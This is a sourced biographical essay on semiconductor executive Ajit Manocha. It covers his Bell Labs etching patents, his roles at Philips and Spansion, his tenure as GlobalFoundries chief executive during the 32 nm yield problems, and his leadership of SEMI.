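# Ajit Manocha: a career from Bell Labs and GlobalFoundries to SEMI

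## Who Ajit Manocha is and the industry he worked in

Ajit Manocha is an Indian-American semiconductor executive. Since March 2017 he has been president and chief executive of SEMI, the global trade association for the chip and electronics manufacturing supply chain. He began as a research scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories and later ran manufacturing at Philips Semiconductors and operations at the memory-chip company Spansion. From 2011 to 2014 he was chief executive of GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer of chips. Nearly all his main posts before SEMI involved making chips rather than designing or selling them.

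Manocha was still president and chief executive of SEMI in the first week of December 2026. SEMI (2026) released its quarterly figures on sales of chipmaking equipment on 3 December, and EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026) includes a comment from him in that role. SEMI does not appear to have announced a successor. A different association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, did announce a change of leader that year. SIA (2026) said in January that John Neuffer would retire in the middle of the year after 11 years as its head.

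### Career timeline

The order of Manocha's main jobs is reasonably certain, but the early dates are unclear because SEMI's *Ajit Manocha*, the fullest of the biographies his employers have written, lists his posts without years.

- **From about 1980–82 (start uncertain, end unknown):** research scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories; he also worked at AT&T Microelectronics.
- **Dates uncertain:** executive vice president and chief manufacturing officer of Philips Semiconductors, now NXP.
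- **Dates uncertain, after 2003 and before GlobalFoundries:** executive vice president of worldwide operations at Spansion.
- **Dates uncertain, before GlobalFoundries:** adviser to the Advanced Technology Investment Company (ATIC), the Abu Dhabi state investor that controlled GlobalFoundries.
- **2011 to 2014:** chief executive of GlobalFoundries, then an adviser to it (end date uncertain).
- **July 2014 to September 2017:** board member of POET Technologies, a developer of optical and electronic chips, which he joined as executive vice chairman.
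- **1 March 2017 to the present:** president and chief executive of SEMI.

Ajit Manocha's first job out of university was at Bell Labs in the 1980s, according to the 3D InCites interview *A conversation with SEMI's Ajit Manocha* (2024). When SEMI (2017) announced his appointment that February, it credited him with more than 35 years in the industry. If both sources are right, he joined Bell Labs between 1980 and early 1982.

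The lower limit for Spansion comes from the company's history. According to Spansion's *Form 10-K* for 2008, its annual report to the US securities regulator, founders AMD and Fujitsu reorganised their joint flash-memory business under another name in 2003, and the company became Spansion only later. The role at ATIC appears in Semiconductor Today's *POET appoints Ajit Manocha as executive vice chairman* (2014) but not in SEMI's biography.

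Manocha succeeded Denny McGuirk at SEMI and kept his seat on POET's board for another six months. He then gave up the seat to devote his time to SEMI, according to Semiconductor Today's *POET appoints Jean-Louis Malinge to board* (2017).

### How a factory makes a chip

Chipmakers make many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The largest wafers in production are 300 mm across, according to SEMI (2026). Each chip is called a die until it is packaged, and the factory that makes the chips is called a fab.

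A fab builds the circuits up in layers. A machine first deposits a thin film, such as metal or an insulating material, over the whole wafer. To pattern the film, the fab coats it with a light-sensitive material and shines light on it through a mask that carries the layer's design. A developing liquid then washes away part of the coating, leaving only the parts of the film that should stay covered. Etching removes the uncovered film.

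Early etching used liquid chemicals, which tend to eat sideways beneath the coating as well as downwards. This sideways etching ruins narrow lines, though it matters little for wide ones. Plasma (dry) etching uses an electrically excited gas instead and can cut almost straight down. Manocha worked on this technique at Bell Labs.

The fab repeats the cycle of deposition, patterning and etching many times, and each new layer has to line up with those below it. Electrical probes then test the dies. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and the dies that passed are packaged and tested again. Most equipment spending goes to the first part of this sequence, wafer processing. In July 2026 SEMI forecast that chipmakers would spend $165.9 billion on manufacturing equipment that year, including $143.9 billion for wafer processing, $15.3 billion for testing, and $6.7 billion for assembly and packaging.

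Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A company pays to process the whole wafer however many dies work, so a higher yield lowers the cost of each working die. Suppose a finished wafer costs $3,000 and holds 500 dies. Each working die costs $12 if half of them work and $6.67 if 90 percent do. Small losses also compound. If a process has 500 steps and each ruins 0.1 percent of the remaining dies, only about 61 percent work at the end. Much of a manufacturing chief's job is to find the steps that cause these losses.

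A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named by a length such as 32 nm (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). The length once matched the size of a feature on the chip, but it is now more like a model name. A newer node packs more circuitry into the same area. It also requires new equipment and steps, so yield usually starts low and engineers have to raise it again. A manufacturer can therefore have a node in production and still be unable to deliver enough working chips to its customers.

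### Designing chips and making them

Chip companies divide design and manufacturing in three ways. An integrated device manufacturer designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A fabless company designs chips and pays someone else to make them. A foundry makes chips that others design, and a "pure-play" foundry does nothing else, so it does not compete with its customers.

The split exists because fabs are expensive. Spansion planned to spend $1.2 billion on a single advanced fab, SP1, which it began building in early 2007. A company that owns a fab bears that cost whether or not its products sell, while a foundry can spread it over many customers, whose good and bad years may not coincide. But a fabless company depends on its foundry. If the foundry has poor yield, the company has few quick remedies, because moving a design to another foundry usually means reworking it.

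Before joining GlobalFoundries, Manocha worked mainly for integrated manufacturers. AT&T made chips through AT&T Microelectronics, with Bell Labs as its research arm. Philips Semiconductors designed and made its own chips, but also part-owned SSMC, a foundry in Singapore that it set up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that pioneered the foundry business. Spansion designed, made and sold flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. At the time of its report for 2008, it operated three fabs and four assembly and test plants.

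GlobalFoundries also came out of an integrated manufacturer, the American processor company AMD. In a 2005 Form SC 13D, AMD described its primary business as the manufacture and sale of semiconductor products. Within a few years it was struggling to pay for new generations of fabs while competing with Intel, a much larger rival. In March 2009 AMD moved its factories into a new company, GlobalFoundries. ATIC supplied cash and took the majority stake, and AMD kept a minority. AMD became a fabless company and bought its processors from its former factories.

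This helped AMD more than it helped GlobalFoundries, which began with only one customer, its former parent, whose products had shaped its factories. A foundry needs many customers, so ATIC bought Chartered Semiconductor, an established foundry in Singapore, and combined the two. By the middle of 2014, just after Manocha's time as chief executive, GlobalFoundries owned five fabs for 200 mm wafers and three for 300 mm wafers. The customers that Semiconductor Today listed then included AMD, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm, as well as Samsung and STMicroelectronics, which have fabs of their own.

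AMD helped create two of Manocha's employers. In 1993, AMD and Fujitsu founded the business that became Spansion, and AMD later supplied GlobalFoundries' first factories.

### SEMI and SIA

SEMI's traditional members are the companies that sell fabs their machines, wafers and chemicals. The name once stood for Semiconductor Equipment and Materials International. The association now says it reaches more than 4,000 companies and 1.5 million professionals, in chip design and electronics as well as manufacturing. It runs the SEMICON trade shows, develops technical standards, lobbies governments and publishes market statistics from data that its members submit.

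SIA is the lobby group of the US chip industry, and its members design or make chips. It says they account for 99 percent of the American industry by revenue, and that it also represents nearly two-thirds of non-US chip firms. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, chairs SIA's board for 2026, while the latest elections to SEMI's board included suppliers such as Tim Archer of Lam Research, which makes etching and deposition machines, and Doris Hsu of GlobalWafers, which makes wafers. SEMI's board is not limited to suppliers, though. Tetsuro Higashi, the chairman of the Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, won a seat in the same elections.

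SIA mostly represents chipmakers, and SEMI mostly represents their suppliers. Their interests can easily align, as when a government subsidy for a new fab gives an SIA member a factory and SEMI members an order. Their positions differ when a government restricts equipment sales to foreign chipmakers, because the suppliers lose the revenue. Manocha has held office in both associations. While he ran GlobalFoundries, he was vice chairman and then chairman of SIA, according to SEMI's *Ajit Manocha*, an earlier version of the association's biography of him.

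### The sources for his career

Most of the published record consists of short biographies from employers or host organisations, and they repeat one another. The earlier SEMI biography credits Manocha with "several patents" from his time at Bell Labs. The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, published a biography with much of the same wording but "more than a dozen" patents, and SEMI's current text also has the higher figure. None of the three lists the patents. Because they all appear to derive from the same text, their agreement on a point is little stronger as evidence than a single biography.

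Employers also choose what to include. SEMI's *Meet Ajit*, a page of career highlights, has entries for GlobalFoundries, Philips and Bell Labs but none for Spansion. On the same page, SEMI credits Manocha with guiding GlobalFoundries into the top three pure-play foundries. In 2014 Peter Copetti, then chairman of POET, said it had risen from the fourth-largest foundry in the world to the second. Both rankings may be correct if they refer to different years or lists, but Copetti was introducing Manocha to shareholders as POET's new vice chairman and had an incentive to choose the higher one.

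Manocha's interviews include details that no biography contains. He told 3D InCites about his training in chemistry in India and said that landing at Bell Labs felt like hitting the jackpot. Such recollections are good evidence of how he sees his career, but weaker evidence of what happened in a factory decades earlier, which an interviewer can seldom check. When he discusses the industry's future, he is also speaking as the head of its suppliers' association, which benefits from optimism. *SEMI CEO sees US$3 trillion chip industry by 2035* (Liu, 2026) reports that he called annual revenue of $2 trillion by 2035 entirely achievable, which is $1 trillion less than the figure in the headline.

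Patents, company filings and market rankings are stronger evidence, because the people who produced them were not writing Manocha's biography and mostly worked at the time of the events. A patent examiner has to accept an invention as new, and the printed patent lists the inventors and the filing date, so anyone can count Manocha's patents. A patent does not show that other companies used the invention.

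Company filings have to include bad news, and the law punishes false statements in them, though companies still have an interest in how they present themselves. In its filing for 2008, Spansion reported a net loss of about $2.4 billion on sales of about $2.3 billion, and a bankruptcy petition on 1 March 2009. SEMI's biography of Manocha lists his Spansion post without mentioning the loss or the bankruptcy. These events don't show that Manocha was responsible. The years he worked there are uncertain, and the company blamed oversupply in flash memory, the recession and its failure to raise outside money.

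Market rankings come from research firms that apply one measure to every company. According to the same Spansion filing, the firm iSuppli put Spansion's share of the 2008 market for NOR flash, one of the two main types of flash memory, at 38 percent, the largest in the world. Spansion went bankrupt the next year. SEMI and Copetti both credit Manocha with raising GlobalFoundries in the rankings, but a higher ranking is evidence about sales and doesn't show whether the company made money.

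## From research at Bell Labs to running factories at Philips and Spansion

Manocha trained as a chemist, but sources disagree about where. According to his 3D InCites interview, von Trapp's *Leading The Charge to One Trillion Dollars* (2024), he completed his undergraduate and graduate studies in India before moving to the United States for a research job at Bell Labs. Wikipedia lists Kansas State University. Both could be right if he also studied in Kansas and the interview left it out, though that fits poorly with his description of Bell Labs as his first job out of university. The Indian degrees are better supported because he gave that account himself. Kansas State's degree records could settle whether he attended.

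### Etching without carbon

The research Manocha describes in most detail is his work on the gases used in plasma etching. Fluorocarbons, which are compounds of carbon and fluorine, left polymer on wafers during etching. He told von Trapp that he solved this by developing and patenting a process that used nitrogen trifluoride (NF3) instead. Bell Labs was certainly working with fluorocarbons at the time. Mogab's *Device fabrication by plasma etching*, which the company patented in 1980, covers a family of etching gases that combined fluorocarbons with other elements such as chlorine.

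The polymer forms because electrons in the plasma, accelerated by an electric field, split molecules of a fluorocarbon such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF4) into fluorine atoms and fragments that contain carbon. The fluorine etches the silicon by bonding with it to make silicon tetrafluoride, a gas that pumps remove. Some of the carbon fragments also leave as gas, but others stick to the wafer and link into chains, forming a film chemically similar to Teflon. The film can block further etching or get between two layers that need to touch.

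NF3 also splits easily and releases fluorine, which etches the silicon in the same way. The leftover nitrogen leaves as a gas, and the polymer chains can't form because NF3 contains no carbon. A later patent, *Anisotropic silicon etching in fluorinated plasma*, uses NF3 or a similar gas to supply the fluorine and adds a carbon-containing gas, CHF3, to form polymer.

Engineers sometimes want polymer residue on the side walls of a groove. The residue stops sideways etching, which makes the cut straighter (Somashekhar, 1999). Pure NF3 doesn't provide that protection, so it etches in all directions. It also doesn't remove every source of carbon, since the light-sensitive coating on the wafer is usually a carbon compound.

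### What he patented

Patent Leaderboard's *Ajit S. Manocha* lists ten US patents. TREA's *Ajit S. Manocha* lists nine of them, all but the latest.

| Date of grant | US patent | Title | Co-inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | 4,426,246 | Plasma pretreatment with BCl3 to remove passivation formed by fluorine-etch | Kravitz, Willenbrock |
| November 1985 | 4,554,048 | Anisotropic etching | None |
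| February 1989 | 4,807,013 | Polysilicon fillet | None |
| November 1991 | 5,068,207 | Method for producing a planar surface in integrated circuit manufacturing | Yu |
| January 1992 | 5,084,415 | Metallization processing | Rana |
| June 1992 | 5,124,014 | Method of forming oxide layers by bias ECR plasma deposition | Foo, Miner, Pai |
| August 1992 | 5,135,886 | Integrated circuit fabrication utilizing amorphous layers | Nanda, Rana |
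| August 1992 | 5,141,897 | Method of making integrated circuit interconnection | Rana |
| July 1994 | 5,328,872 | Method of integrated circuit manufacturing using deposited oxide | Rana, Roberts, Velaga |
| October 1995 | 5,461,005 | Method of forming silicide in integrated circuit manufacture | Merchant, Singh |

None of the titles mentions replacing fluorocarbons. The earliest patent, *Plasma pretreatment with BCl3 to remove passivation formed by fluorine-etch*, by Kravitz, Manocha and Willenbrock, is the closest to Manocha's story. It uses NF3, but the invention is the BCl3 pretreatment.

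The inventors' example is a 64-kilobit memory chip with two layers of polysilicon, a form of silicon made of many small crystals. The engineers patterned the upper layer with two etches. The first, with a chlorine plasma, cut almost straight down, which kept the lines close to their intended width. But it left a thread of polysilicon under an overhang at the edge of the lower layer, where the thread could short-circuit a memory cell. The second, with NF3, also etched sideways and removed the thread, but it took about half a micrometre off a two-micrometre line.

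Once a fluorine-containing gas had been in the chamber, chlorine no longer etched silicon properly on the next wafers. Engineers could restore the chamber by running a high-power chlorine plasma, typically for 30 minutes, or by washing the equipment in hydrochloric acid, but both were too slow for a factory. Kravitz, Manocha and Willenbrock instead ran a boron trichloride (BCl3) plasma, which restored it in about three minutes. In another version, they began the etch with a mixture of boron trichloride and chlorine, then switched to chlorine alone once the silicon started to etch.

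Kravitz and colleagues chose NF3 because it etched quickly and removed silicon up to 40 times as fast as the silicon dioxide beneath. They credited the NF3 etch to an earlier Bell Labs patent, *Plasma etching of silicon*, which isn't on Manocha's list. The patent covers fluorine-containing gases and names NF3 as suitable.

Manocha helped patent a process that used NF3, but the 1984 patent doesn't make him the inventor of the NF3 etch. He may have been thinking of his 1985 patent on anisotropic etching or of an application that never became a patent. Or the interview may have conflated the invention with his work on making it usable in production.

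His third patent deals with a side effect of better etching. A plasma that cuts straight down leaves steps with nearly vertical walls, which the next film may not cover evenly. Material can also remain at the foot of a wall and cause a short circuit. *Polysilicon fillet* (Manocha, 1989) describes putting a wedge of polysilicon in the corner to give the next film a gentler slope to cover.

In this method, a fab first covers the whole step with polysilicon, preferably 1.5 to 3 times as thick as the step is high. Measured vertically, the coating is about twice as thick beside the wall as elsewhere. A plasma that etches only downwards therefore clears the flat areas first, and if the fab stops etching then, a rounded wedge of polysilicon remains against the wall.

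Engineers already knew how to make such wedges from silicon dioxide. But where the layer underneath was also silicon dioxide, the etch could eat into it, and preventing this took more precision than a factory might manage. Manocha made the wedges from polysilicon, which chlorine removes much faster than silicon dioxide, so the etch left the lower layer intact. He had applied for the patent in October 1984, then abandoned that application and continued with a new one. The patent office granted it more than four years after the original filing.

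### Ten patents or more than a dozen

GlobalFoundries (2011) credited Manocha with "more than a dozen U.S. and international patents for several inventions" when it announced his appointment as permanent chief executive. That is consistent with his ten US patents, because an inventor needs a separate patent in each country. The boron trichloride invention also led to applications in Britain, France, the Netherlands, West Germany and Japan. The British and French publication numbers have the codes for granted patents, and the Japanese one has the code for an application that had passed examination. Those three and the ten US patents make 13.

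The biography's claim is therefore credible, but a reader could easily take it to mean more than a dozen separate inventions. Later versions make this misreading more likely. SVEC's *Mr. Ajit Manocha* (2020), the page for his induction into the Silicon Valley Engineering Council's Hall of Fame, credits him with "over a dozen patents" without mentioning other countries. It also calls them the foundation for modern microelectronics manufacturing. That overstates the importance of the two inventions described above, which were useful solutions to particular factory problems.

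### Did he pioneer reactive ion etching?

The case for his Hall of Fame induction also included a claim that he pioneered reactive ion etching. In this form of plasma etching, the wafer sits on the powered electrode. A negative voltage builds up there and pulls positive ions from the plasma almost straight down. Their impact helps the reactive gas etch the bottom of a groove. Far fewer ions hit the side walls, so the walls lose much less material.

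Donnelly and Kornblit (2013), in *Plasma etching*, trace the technique to people other than Manocha. In the early 1960s, Martin Lepselter of Bell Labs was etching platinum by sputtering, or knocking atoms off a surface with ions. In the late 1960s, Stephen Irving of Signetics used an oxygen plasma to strip the light-sensitive coating from wafers, and recognised that fluorine and chlorine compounds could etch other materials. Hosokawa and colleagues then combined the physical and chemical approaches by feeding such compounds into sputtering equipment. In 1975, at least five years before Manocha's likely start at Bell Labs, Texas Instruments processed the first device etched entirely without liquids.

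Bell Labs, too, had worked on reactive ion etching, also called reactive sputter etching, before Manocha's first patent. Maydan's *Reactive Sputter Etching of Silicon*, with a US application dated February 1980, described straight-sided etching in a chlorine plasma. Kravitz, Manocha and Willenbrock cited a 1979 article called "Reactive Ion Etching of Silicon".

Manocha plausibly helped to make the technique practical for mass production, but he can't have invented it or been among the first to use it. His patents place him in Allentown, Pennsylvania, where Bell Labs had a development line for new chips. *Plasma etch considerations for the mega-bit DRAM* (1987) describes 18 months of work there on new plasma processes for a million-bit memory chip with features one micrometre wide. His own share in that project is unclear.

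### From the laboratory to the factory

Manocha is nearly the only source for the account of his move into management. As his patent applications accumulated, Bell Labs promoted him from member of technical staff to supervisor. Von Trapp equates that position with a vice president of research and development today, which seems generous, since supervisors were among the lower levels of management at Bell Labs.

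Manocha wanted his group to break records for patent applications. By his account, it filed more than any other department, but its members were unhappy, and one told him, "These are all your ideas, not my ideas." The head of human resources advised him to stop micromanaging and let people develop their own ideas. He says he took the advice, and that productivity and patent applications then rose further.

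His patents are consistent with this account but do not confirm it. The only two in his name alone date from the mid-1980s, if *Polysilicon fillet* is dated by its original application, and all seven granted from 1991 onwards have co-inventors. But a supervisor with a larger group would probably share more patents anyway. Patent Leaderboard ranks him 153rd of 1,150 inventors in Allentown, which is a good position, but the ranking is weak evidence about his group because its members could obtain patents without him.

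Manocha became interested in factories because processes that worked at Bell Labs ran into trouble in production. He asked for a temporary posting in manufacturing to see the problem from the production side, and the company sent him to fix its fab in Madrid in the 1990s. He recalls a conflict over working hours, because a fab runs day and night and his Spanish staff wanted more days off rather than more money. He says he respected that but demanded productivity while they were at work, and that the fab became productive.

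His account gives no figures for yield, output or cost, so it's unclear how bad the fab was when he arrived or how much of any improvement was his doing. The posting helps explain his later career, because he went from inventing individual process steps to being responsible for whether a whole factory worked.

He then managed the merger of AT&T Microelectronics with the chip business of NCR, a computer maker that AT&T had bought in 1991. This also rests on his word, and the interview only lists the merger among his jobs, without giving its date or the factories and staff it affected.

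### Philips Semiconductors and NXP

According to GlobalFoundries' 2011 announcement, Manocha had been in charge of worldwide chip manufacturing, supply chain management and purchasing for Philips' semiconductor division. Supply chain management meant matching the factories' output to customers' orders. Purchasing meant buying what the factories needed, including machines, wafers and chemicals, so he was a customer of the kinds of companies he now represents at SEMI.

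The announcement is good evidence of his title and duties, since GlobalFoundries would have taken a risk by inventing them for a well-known executive. But it gives no dates or results, so it doesn't show whether costs fell or yields rose while he was in charge.

In 2006 Philips sold most of the division to private-equity investors, and it became NXP. According to von Trapp, Manocha advised on and co-led the separation. A head of manufacturing and purchasing would have had a lot of work in such a split, because shared factories, services and supplier contracts have to be divided. Von Trapp doesn't explain which parts Manocha led or with whom. If he did take part, he was probably with the company in or shortly before 2006, which is the best available clue to when he held this job.

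### Spansion's factories

Manocha next ran worldwide operations at Spansion. If he left Philips around the time of the separation, he reached Spansion as it was making an expensive mistake. Its planners had forecast in 2006 that revenue would grow enough to justify SP1, the $1.2 billion fab. Prices fell steeply in the first half of 2007, just after construction began, but Spansion kept building because it expected the market to recover and hoped the new fab would reduce its costs. The company lost $263.5 million that year and about nine times as much in 2008.

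Spansion's products made the problem worse. At least half of its sales had been to phone makers, mostly of NOR flash, which works well for running software directly from memory. As phones began to store more music, pictures and video, their makers moved to NAND flash, which is cheaper for storing data. Spansion was spending heavily on advanced factories to keep phone customers even as prices fell.

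Spansion's chief executive, Bertrand Cambou, resigned on 2 February 2009 (Savastano, 2009), and Boaz Eitan became interim president. The company's Japanese subsidiary, which owned fabs, filed for creditor protection on 10 February, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy on 1 March. By then John Kispert was chief executive, and the company had announced plans to cut its workforce by 35 percent, according to Evertiq's *Spansion with bankruptcy protection*.

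Spansion temporarily shut factories during the first half of that quarter. A copy of its quarterly results in an investor forum thread, *Spansion*, lists $104 million in costs from underused factories, mostly because of these shutdowns, and shows capital spending falling from $177 million to $7 million in a year. A forum copy is weak evidence for exact figures, but the general picture agrees with Spansion's annual reports.

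By its 2009 annual report, Spansion had cut its fabs from three to one, in Austin, Texas, and its assembly and test plants from four to two, in Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. It had left much of the phone market and adopted a "fab lite" strategy, using outside manufacturers as well as its own fab. Sales fell by about 40 percent to $1.4 billion, but the company made a small profit in the second half of 2009.

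It is unclear how much of this happened under Manocha. An operations chief would normally have played a large part in building SP1, closing factories and moving production, but Manocha may have inherited the plan for SP1 and left before the closures. In November 2011 he said he had been part of the vision for GlobalFoundries since its inception three years earlier. This could mean that he was already advising ATIC in late 2008, before Spansion's bankruptcy, though he might have held both roles at once or been speaking loosely.

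## GlobalFoundries, 2011 to 2014

ATIC and the board of GlobalFoundries appointed Ajit Manocha, then an adviser to ATIC, as the company's interim chief executive on 16 June 2011. GlobalFoundries (2011) also announced that Doug Grose, the founding chief executive, would become a senior adviser and that Chia Song Hwee, the chief operating officer, would leave the post in August. James Norling, a former chairman of Chartered Semiconductor, became executive chairman, and Ibrahim Ajami, who ran ATIC, became vice chairman.

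Norling said the change was made because customers wanted more capacity, faster technology and "greater agility". RCR Wireless News' *GlobalFoundries culls top tier management, ex-Motorola man placed in charge* (2011) described it as a firing and cited insiders who blamed poor execution. A few days later, Clarke (2011), in *Analyst*, reported that analysts at Nomura had traced the change to low yields on the 32 nm process at the former AMD factory in Dresden, and to the factory being slow to start working like a foundry. AMD's later statements support the analysts on yield.

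Norling had already begun looking for a permanent chief executive, but on 31 October the board gave Manocha the job. According to GLOBALFOUNDRIES, the directors interviewed several outstanding candidates and decided that Manocha, who was already at the company, was the best. A month earlier AMD had publicly blamed the Dresden plant for a shortage of chips, so the directors either saw an improvement not yet visible to outsiders or trusted him to produce one.

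### Six billion dollars or twelve

Reports of his appointment mention spending plans of both $6 billion and $12 billion. By the end of May 2011, ATIC had put a little over $6 billion into GlobalFoundries: $2.1 billion to buy AMD's factories, $3.1 billion to buy Chartered and about $1 billion for a new fab in New York State. It planned to spend roughly another $6 billion by the end of 2012. The $12 billion figure in *Globalfoundries Begins Search for New CEO Amid $12 Billion Spending Plan* (Burt, 2011) combines the past and planned spending.

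A third figure, $5.4 billion in The National's *Abu Dhabi controlled chip maker doubles spend to $5.4bn*, is the company's capital spending target for 2011 alone, so it overlaps with the others. ATIC had intended to start building a fab in Abu Dhabi as part of the plan, but put it on hold in 2011 because of weak markets. Spending elsewhere stayed high, at $3.8 billion in 2012 with $4.4 billion planned for 2013, according to MacSurfer's *GlobalFoundries Plans $4.4 Billion Spending as Chip Demand Rises*.

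### The 32 nm problem

Dresden's 32 nm process was difficult partly because it introduced new materials as well as smaller features. In a transistor, a voltage on an electrode called the gate switches the current in the silicon below, and a thin insulating layer separates the gate from the silicon. Chipmakers had thinned this layer so much that current leaked through it. High-k metal gate technology uses a different insulator, which can be thicker without weakening the gate's control, and a metal gate instead of a polysilicon one. GlobalFoundries' engineers had to learn to work with both new materials at production scale.

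AMD had complained about GlobalFoundries' yields in July 2010, almost a year before Manocha took over. According to The Register's *AMD rejigs fab pact with GlobalFoundries*, AMD postponed Llano, a chip that combined a processor with graphics, and brought forward a smaller chip that TSMC made for it. AMD also began to renegotiate how it paid GlobalFoundries.

In April, AMD (2011) announced a new arrangement for paying GlobalFoundries. It had been paying on a "cost-plus" basis, which covered the cost of each wafer plus a margin, regardless of how many dies worked. For 2011, AMD would take a fixed number of wafers each quarter, paying a fixed price per 45 nm wafer but only for working dies on 32 nm products. Cost-plus would return in 2012, with an extra quarterly payment if GlobalFoundries kept enough 32 nm capacity available. AMD's finance chief put the extra payments at $400 million in total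 and said they were tied to yield.

The companies did not publish their prices, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a wafer costs GlobalFoundries $5,000 to process and holds 200 dies. AMD would pay $5,500 per wafer under cost-plus pricing, or $60 per good die under the 2011 arrangement.

| | 25% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 50 | 100 |
| Manufacturing cost per good die | $100 | $50 |
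| **Cost-plus** | | |
| AMD pays per good die | $110 | $55 |
| GlobalFoundries' profit per wafer | $500 | $500 |
| **Payment per good die** | | |
| AMD pays per good die | $60 | $60 |
| GlobalFoundries' profit or loss per wafer | $2,000 loss | $1,000 profit |

Under cost-plus pricing, AMD bears the cost of bad dies, and GlobalFoundries earns the same margin whether or not its yield improves. When AMD pays only for good dies, GlobalFoundries bears the cost of the bad ones, and in this example it loses money until yield reaches about 42 percent. The companies had just switched from the first arrangement to the second when Manocha took over.

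The contract didn't fully protect AMD. AMD took a fixed number of wafers, so a low yield still left it with fewer chips to sell.

### The shortage and the recovery

AMD's finance chief said in April 2011 that 32 nm yields were "on target", but by September they clearly weren't. AMD cut its forecast for third-quarter revenue growth from about 10 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. Shimpi (2011) reported in *AMD Confirms 32nm Yield Issues at Global Foundries* that AMD mainly blamed "yield, ramp and manufacturing issues" in Dresden, which had limited the supply of Llano. The factory also made fewer 45 nm chips than AMD expected, because the two processes shared some machines.

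Shimpi was more worried about Bulldozer, AMD's next processor, because its die was larger. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so the same process usually gives a lower yield, and each wafer also holds fewer dies.

In March 2012 GlobalFoundries announced that Dresden had shipped 250,000 wafers made with the 32 nm process. Rory Read, AMD's chief executive, said that yields had more than doubled in one quarter and that AMD had ended 2011 with more 32 nm products than it needed (TechPowerUp, *GLOBALFOUNDRIES Dresden Fab Ships 250,000th 32 nm HKMG Wafer*, 2012). In its first five quarters, the 32 nm process had produced more than twice as many wafers as the 45 nm process had at the same stage.

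Read's statement is better evidence of a recovery than the number of wafers, because a shipped wafer can hold many bad dies. But neither company published the yields. A doubling could mean, for example, a rise from 15 to 30 percent or from 40 to 80 percent, and only the second would leave a healthy process. The statement also appeared in a supplier's press release, about two weeks after the companies signed a new contract.

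Manocha credited the recovery to "several organizational and operational changes" in the second half of 2011, without saying what they were. The timing is consistent with his explanation, since a wafer can spend two or three months in an advanced fab and changes he made during the summer would have affected finished chips around the autumn. He had also spent years running factories, experience the job needed.

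The recovery may have had other causes. Yields on a new process normally rise with time, and the Dresden team had been working on this one since well before June. The April contract had given the company a strong reason to improve before Manocha arrived. Yields may also have been unusually poor in the third quarter, which would make the next quarter look better. Manocha probably deserves some credit for the speed of the recovery, but his contribution is hard to separate from that of the engineers who knew the process.

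### Loosening the tie to AMD

AMD and GlobalFoundries changed their contract again in March 2012. AMD gave up its remaining shares in GlobalFoundries and agreed to pay $425 million in cash (AMD, 2012). In return, GlobalFoundries temporarily waived its exclusive right to make certain 28 nm processors, so AMD could have them made elsewhere. For 2012 they also agreed on "take or pay" terms, under which a customer pays for an agreed quantity even if it takes less.

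AMD gained a second source of supply after a year in which it had lost sales because it depended on Dresden. GlobalFoundries gained cash and a guaranteed level of orders, and ATIC became its sole owner. The change in ownership probably also made it easier for GlobalFoundries to sell to AMD's competitors, who had less reason to worry about a rival's stake in their manufacturer. But GlobalFoundries gave up the 2012 bonus as part of the deal, so if it would otherwise have earned the full $400 million, it was only $25 million better off in cash.

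Demand for PCs then weakened, and AMD could not use all the wafers it had promised to buy. In December 2012, it agreed to pay $320 million to reduce its fourth-quarter orders to about $115 million (AMD, 2012). The cancellation fee was almost three times the value of the remaining orders, but AMD could spread the payments over the following year. The agreement saved AMD cash at a difficult time and kept it from stocking chips it might not sell.

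GlobalFoundries received compensation and new commitments for about $1.15 billion of orders in 2013 and $250 million in the first quarter of 2014. But it lost work for factories it had spent heavily to expand, and AMD said it would contribute less to GlobalFoundries' research costs.

AMD was still GlobalFoundries' biggest customer in late 2012, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi microchip maker eyes $4.5bn in revenues*. The orders it promised for 2013 equalled about a quarter of GlobalFoundries' revenue that year. In April 2014, after Manocha had left, AMD agreed to buy another $1.2 billion of chips that year, including graphics and game-console chips (AMD, 2014). GlobalFoundries had become much less dependent on AMD than in 2009, when it had no other customer, but a fall in PC sales could still hurt it.

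### Second place

GlobalFoundries sold $4.56 billion of chips in 2012, 31 percent more than in 2011, as estimated by the research firm IC Insights and reported in Fudzilla's *TSMC still leading contract chipmaker*. That made it the second-largest foundry, behind TSMC at $17.1 billion. It had been third in 2011, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Top 12 semiconductor foundries of 2012* (2012). Peter Copetti later claimed that it rose from fourth to second, but he may have been counting from an earlier year or using another ranking.

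Another research firm, Gartner, also ranked GlobalFoundries second. It attributed the rise to strong 32 nm yields and to available capacity in Dresden for processes below 45 nm, while UMC, a Taiwanese competitor, lost market share because it shipped fewer wafers. Gartner's account is the best independent evidence that the recovery in Dresden mattered commercially, but the company had planned much of the capacity there before Manocha became chief executive.

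The audited accounts of ATIC's parent, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, are less flattering. Its *Consolidated financial statements* for 2012 report wafer sales of 14.6 billion dirhams, or about $4.0 billion, up 26 percent from $3.2 billion. But that total includes about $703 million in cash and shares that AMD handed over in March, not for wafers but for permission to use another manufacturer. Without it, sales would have been about $3.3 billion, only 4 percent more than in 2011.

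That adjustment may be too large, because the companies negotiated the waiver and the wafer prices together, and AMD might have accepted higher prices if the waiver had cost less. Still, the factories' business grew by much less than 31 percent.

GlobalFoundries' claim to second place also depended partly on how analysts classified Samsung's work for Apple. IC Insights estimated Samsung's foundry sales at $4.33 billion, more than the $4.0 billion for GlobalFoundries in Mubadala's accounts. IC Insights' *Samsung Jumps to #3 in 2012 Foundry Ranking* (2013) attributes 89 percent of Samsung's foundry sales to Apple. Gartner ranked Samsung fifth, and in later rankings it counted only some of the Apple processors that Samsung made as foundry work.

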